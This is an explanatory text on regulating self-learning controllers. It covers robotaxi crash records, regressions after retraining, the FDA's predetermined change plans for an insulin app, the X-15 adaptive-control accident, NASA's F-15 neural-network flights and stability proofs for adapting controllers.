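Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can have far fewer crashes than human drivers in the same cities, so an authority has no reason to dismiss the same claim from another company as impossible. But that record is poor evidence that the other company's claim is true, because its cars may have different sensors, training data, software and remote staff. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to Waymo, and they mention two American programmes, Cruise's and Uber's, that shut down after serious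 crashes. One of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Cruise's record also shows how little an authority can learn from crash counts alone. In 2023 its driverless cars had 38 crashes that met the study's standard, while Waymo's had 16. Waymo's cars covered 9.1 million miles that year, so Cruise's would have had to cover nearly 22 million to have the same rate. Teoh and colleagues could not say which fleet was safer, because only Waymo had published the mileage they needed to calculate a rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. A city can make this reporting a condition of permission without waiting for a federal rule.

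Other companies' failures may be more useful for judging a newcomer than their successes. Waymo's low injury rate reveals almost nothing about how a new company's car will behave around a school bus, but an authority can test that car in the situation described in the recall report. It can do the same with the flooded lane, the cones and the pedestrian under the car. Examiners would have to vary the details, since every developer can read the reports. If the newcomer fails, it has a known problem to fix before deployment. Passing shows only that its car avoids mistakes other developers have already made.

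## Whether approval still holds after the system changes

A reactor operator keeps the same licence for six years while learning from every shift. Experience seldom makes people worse at things they could already do, and the yearly practical test should reveal most cases where it does. A learned controller, however, can lose an ability in a single update, because the same parameters help to produce many behaviours. Retraining a network to correct one mistake may therefore change its response to unrelated situations.

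### A better average and a new fault

Suppose engineers retrain the cargo drone's landing controller because it often misses the marked strip in crosswinds. They run both versions through the same 10,000 simulated landings, with these invented results:

| Condition | Landings | Old version's failures | New version's failures | Failures fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 8,000 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
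| Crosswind | 1,500 | 60 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Low sun | 500 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 70 | 35 | 52 | 17 |

The update halves the overall failure rate, from 0.70% to 0.35%. But the new version fails 17 landings that the old one completed, and its failure rate in low sun rises from 0.4% to 2.2%. The rise in low sun is unlikely to be chance. Of the 11 low-sun landings whose result changed, ten went from success to failure. If the two versions were equally reliable in low sun, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 85 comparisons. The rise may have occurred because the extra crosswind examples all came from overcast days.

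Engineers can keep such cases as regression tests, which every later version has to pass. These tests catch the return of a known fault, but they catch a new fault only if it affects a saved case. A new fault that spoils one landing in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. Waymo's school-bus violations in autumn 2025, for example, followed a software release. If the tests miss a fault, the in-service monitoring that the UN rules require would find it only after release.

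### How much of the old evidence still counts

Suppose the old version has completed 3 million landings in service without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most one in a million, with 95% confidence. The new version can fail only on landings where the old one would also have failed or where the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × q

where d is the share of landings on which the versions behave differently, and q is the new version's failure rate on those landings.

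If the change affects one landing in 1,000 (d), the engineers can concentrate their tests on those landings. After 3,000 of them without a failure, the failure rate on such landings (q) is at most 0.1%, and the new version's overall limit is two failures per million landings. This claim has only 90% confidence, because either the limit on q or the old version's limit could be wrong. Even so, testing the new version from scratch would take about 1.15 million failure-free landings to reach the same limit at that confidence.

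This saving assumes that the new version behaves like the old one on the other 999 landings in 1,000, and that the operating domain has not changed. Engineers may be able to prove the first assumption for ordinary software with one altered line. Retraining a network usually changes almost every output slightly, so they would have to show that the differences don't matter. They can replay recorded sensor data through both versions and compare the commands, but a replay can't show where the new commands would have taken the drone.

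In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control experiment, targeted repairs changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while retraining changed 97%. If these were shares of landings, the repaired drone would need 240,000 failure-free tests to reach the limit of two in a million. The retrained drone would need 2.9 million, more than it would need if the engineers ignored the old record. A company that wants to keep using its old evidence therefore has a strong reason to prefer small repairs. Bayesian methods can give an old record partial weight, but the assessor still has to justify believing that the new version is no worse.

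### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device and some future changes to it at the same time. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and later changes that fit the plan need no new submission.

The FDA (2025) cleared DBLG2, an insulin-dosing app from the French company Diabeloop, with such a plan on 19 December 2025. The app is for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor, forecasts the patient's glucose level and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, so a bad update could harm many patients at once.

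Diabeloop (2026) says the plan lets it add new pumps and glucose sensors that meet FDA requirements. A new pump must first meet the company's preset criteria for software, cybersecurity, compatibility, ease of use, labelling and training materials. The company needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It also hopes to offer the app to children from the age of four, pregnant women and people with type 2 diabetes. These new uses would presumably need new submissions.

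Adding a pump is fairly easy to approve in advance because engineers can list what the pump has to do. A plan for retraining a controller would have to specify the new data, the training procedure, the tests and the limits for passing. A plan that required only a lower average failure rate would have allowed the drone update that failed in low sun. A better plan would also set a limit for each condition and require an investigation of every new failure.

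DBLG2 also changes without any update. A self-learning module uses each patient's glucose and insulin history to adjust the settings for meals, correction doses and background insulin. The FDA cleared this module as part of the product. Several safeguards limit the harm the module could do. The app cuts insulin delivery if it predicts low glucose within 15 minutes, sounds an alarm if glucose falls below 55 milligrams per decilitre, and returns to a pre-programmed background dose if automatic control fails. Patients must also confirm the meal doses the app recommends.

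The clearance relied partly on evidence from earlier versions of the software. Six clinical trials had collected 15,325 patient-weeks of use by adults and 1,594 by adolescents, about 325 patient-years in all. Diabeloop used data from everyday use to address whether results from different software versions applied to the product under review. Requiring another 325 patient-years of trial data for every release would have made it impractical to improve the software often.

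Change control plans are in regular use for insulin controllers. The FDA authorised one for a Medtronic controller in August 2025 (FDA, 2025) and one for another Medtronic controller in February 2026 (FDA, 2026).

### Aircraft updates and repeated examinations

The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a frozen system, which limits how often a developer can update it. Its 2024 roadmap calls for assurance methods that suit the size of the revision, but the agency has apparently issued no general policy on them since. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, warned that certification often takes years and costs millions of dollars, while some carmakers updated their software every couple of weeks. They were too optimistic in arguing that the great advantage of software over pilots is that it won't repeat a mistake once someone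 has fixed it. The table of drone landings shows that a later version can bring an old mistake back.

For systems that learn in service, the FAA says assurance has to address the learning itself. It has suggested that new regulations may be needed, with active performance monitoring or "recurrent certification". These are still suggestions, and the draft aviation standard ED-324 excludes systems that adapt in service.

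Advocates of licensing want something close to recurrent certification. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) included periodic recertification in its licensing proposal and said that testing learning systems after deployment needed research investment. Periodic recertification has not become the general rule for civil products. The FAA has only raised the idea, and the FDA's clearance letter for DBLG2 sets no date for another examination.

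Periodic examinations suit a controller that changes slowly. If an insulin app adjusts its settings over several weeks, a monthly check might find a harmful trend in time. But a controller that changes its parameters 80 times a second goes through 288,000 versions an hour, so monthly tests reveal little about the versions in between. The guarantee for such a controller has to cover how it adapts.

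### The X-15 accident

The three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of them, the X-15-3, had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains. A gain, like K₁ in the autopilot formula, sets how strongly a controller responds to an error. The X-15 flew from dense air almost into space and back, so a gain that worked well in one part of the flight could be far too weak or too strong in another.

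Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could by raising them until it detected signs of instability, then lowering them. Engineers wrote this rule by hand, so the MH-96 was not a learned controller, but its parameters did change in service. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3, which carried the MH-96, at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers.

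On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the timeline. A minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested it for high altitude (NASA, 2015). The aircraft drifted sideways and later entered a spin.

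After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 could oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Adams had apparently forgotten to turn it off when he took manual control, and turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. The electrical fault, not the adaptive controller, caused the emergency, but the controller's oscillation probably removed the last chance of surviving it. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear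 signs of trouble.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident can't show whether such controllers are more dangerous than fixed ones, but this one, on the aircraft's 65th flight, shows how little a good record can reveal about a rare combination of faults. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation. His team also used an older mathematical method that predicts when a control loop will keep oscillating.

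### Neural networks that adapted on an F-15

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks that kept learning during flight in a modified F-15. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to a conventional controller. They compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and adjusted their parameters 80 times a second to reduce the difference. They did not adjust for small errors, which prevented constant adaptation to ordinary variations.

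To simulate damage, the flight computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail. Pulling or pushing the stick then had half its usual effect on pitch and made the aircraft roll even faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with the whole tail working, with the left half frozen, and with the left half frozen while the networks adapted.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. The pitch response generally improved once the networks were adapting, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections make the motion worse. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports that adaptation improved the stability margins in tests with a different simulated failure, which made the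 aircraft less stable in pitch.

When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes analysed the formation flights mathematically, they fixed the networks' parameters at their values from the end of each task. This is a sensible way to study the final controller, but it does not cover the controller while it was changing.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a limiter on the networks' commands, which the team used rather than relying on the networks to behave well. The limiter allowed quick corrections within a narrow window. The window could move slowly, so the networks could still make the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft needs. If a command kept pushing against the edge of the window, the research system disconnected. The team also flew only where it expected structural loads to stay within 70% of the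 design limit. The flights therefore support adaptation within firm limits but give little evidence about a network with full control of the aircraft.

### Keeping a guarantee while the controller adapts

A proof can cover every version that an adaptive controller passes through. Take an aircraft whose roll rate p follows

dp/dt = ap + u

where u is the command and a is a constant that damage has changed to an unknown value. The designers want the roll rate to follow that of an ideal aircraft, pₘ, which obeys dpₘ/dt = −2pₘ + r, where r is the pilot's request. The controller uses u = r − kp and keeps adjusting k:

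dk/dt = γep

Here e = p − pₘ is the error, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The ideal value of k is k* = a + 2, which nobody knows because nobody knows a. But consider the quantity

V = e² + (k − k*)²/γ

If the equations are right, the rate of change of V is −4e², whatever the value of a. Like the Lyapunov functions used in proofs about frozen controllers, V can never grow, so the error stays within a fixed bound while k changes, and nobody has to examine each value of k separately.

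The guarantee has limits. The error can grow for a while as k approaches its ideal value, and even a temporary error might overload a wing. The proof also assumes the control surfaces can carry out every command. If a surface has reached the end of its travel, k keeps changing in response to an error the surface can't correct.

Dydek and colleagues address this second problem by calculating how much of the error comes from the limits of the control surfaces and adapting only to the rest. In a simulated X-15, they cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, while their own design recovered and completed the flight. One simulation cannot establish their claim that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller, and this one treated the electrical disturbance as a fixed loss of control and did not reproduce the pilot's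 recovery from the spin.

NASA chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and a simple adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillations are detected. According to NASA, engineers can relate this design directly to conventional stability margins. In 2013, an F/A-18 aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test the design.

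More recent work puts the guarantee outside the controller. The run-time monitor that Henzinger and colleagues published in 2025 needs no access to the controller, so in principle it can keep working while the controller learns. But a controller that gets worse will need intervention more often, and the whole system will also fail more often. An authority could therefore set a limit on interventions and suspend learning when they exceed it.

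### Freezing a system that has a known fault

Freezing a controller keeps its safety evidence valid as long as the operating domain stays the same, but it also preserves the controller's faults. Suppose a known fault causes one crash every five weeks across a fleet, and approval of the corrected version takes 26 weeks. The fleet will have about five crashes while it waits. If the company releases the correction at once, there might be a 5% chance of a new fault that causes a crash every day for two weeks, which adds an expected 0.7 crashes. Immediate release therefore looks much better unless the chance of such a fault is above about 37%. The company can't know whether the chance is 5% or 40% without running the tests that an immediate release would skip.

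Often the company can restrict the system first and correct it later, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding. A restriction needs much less new evidence than retraining because the controller stays the same. The company can then test the correction without exposing the public to the known fault, and agreeing on the tests in advance in a change control plan can shorten the wait. A restriction doesn't work if the fault can appear anywhere. The authority then has to choose between grounding the fleet and temporarily accepting the risk.

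The case for learning in service is strongest when there is no time to approve a change. A pilot whose tail surface has just jammed can't wait for a new software version, and a fixed controller may be unable to cope. An authority could restrict learning to flights in which the aircraft has detected serious damage, and set limits like those on the F-15. The developer would then have to show that false alarms are rare, because each one would put a healthy aircraft under a controller that is still learning to fly it.
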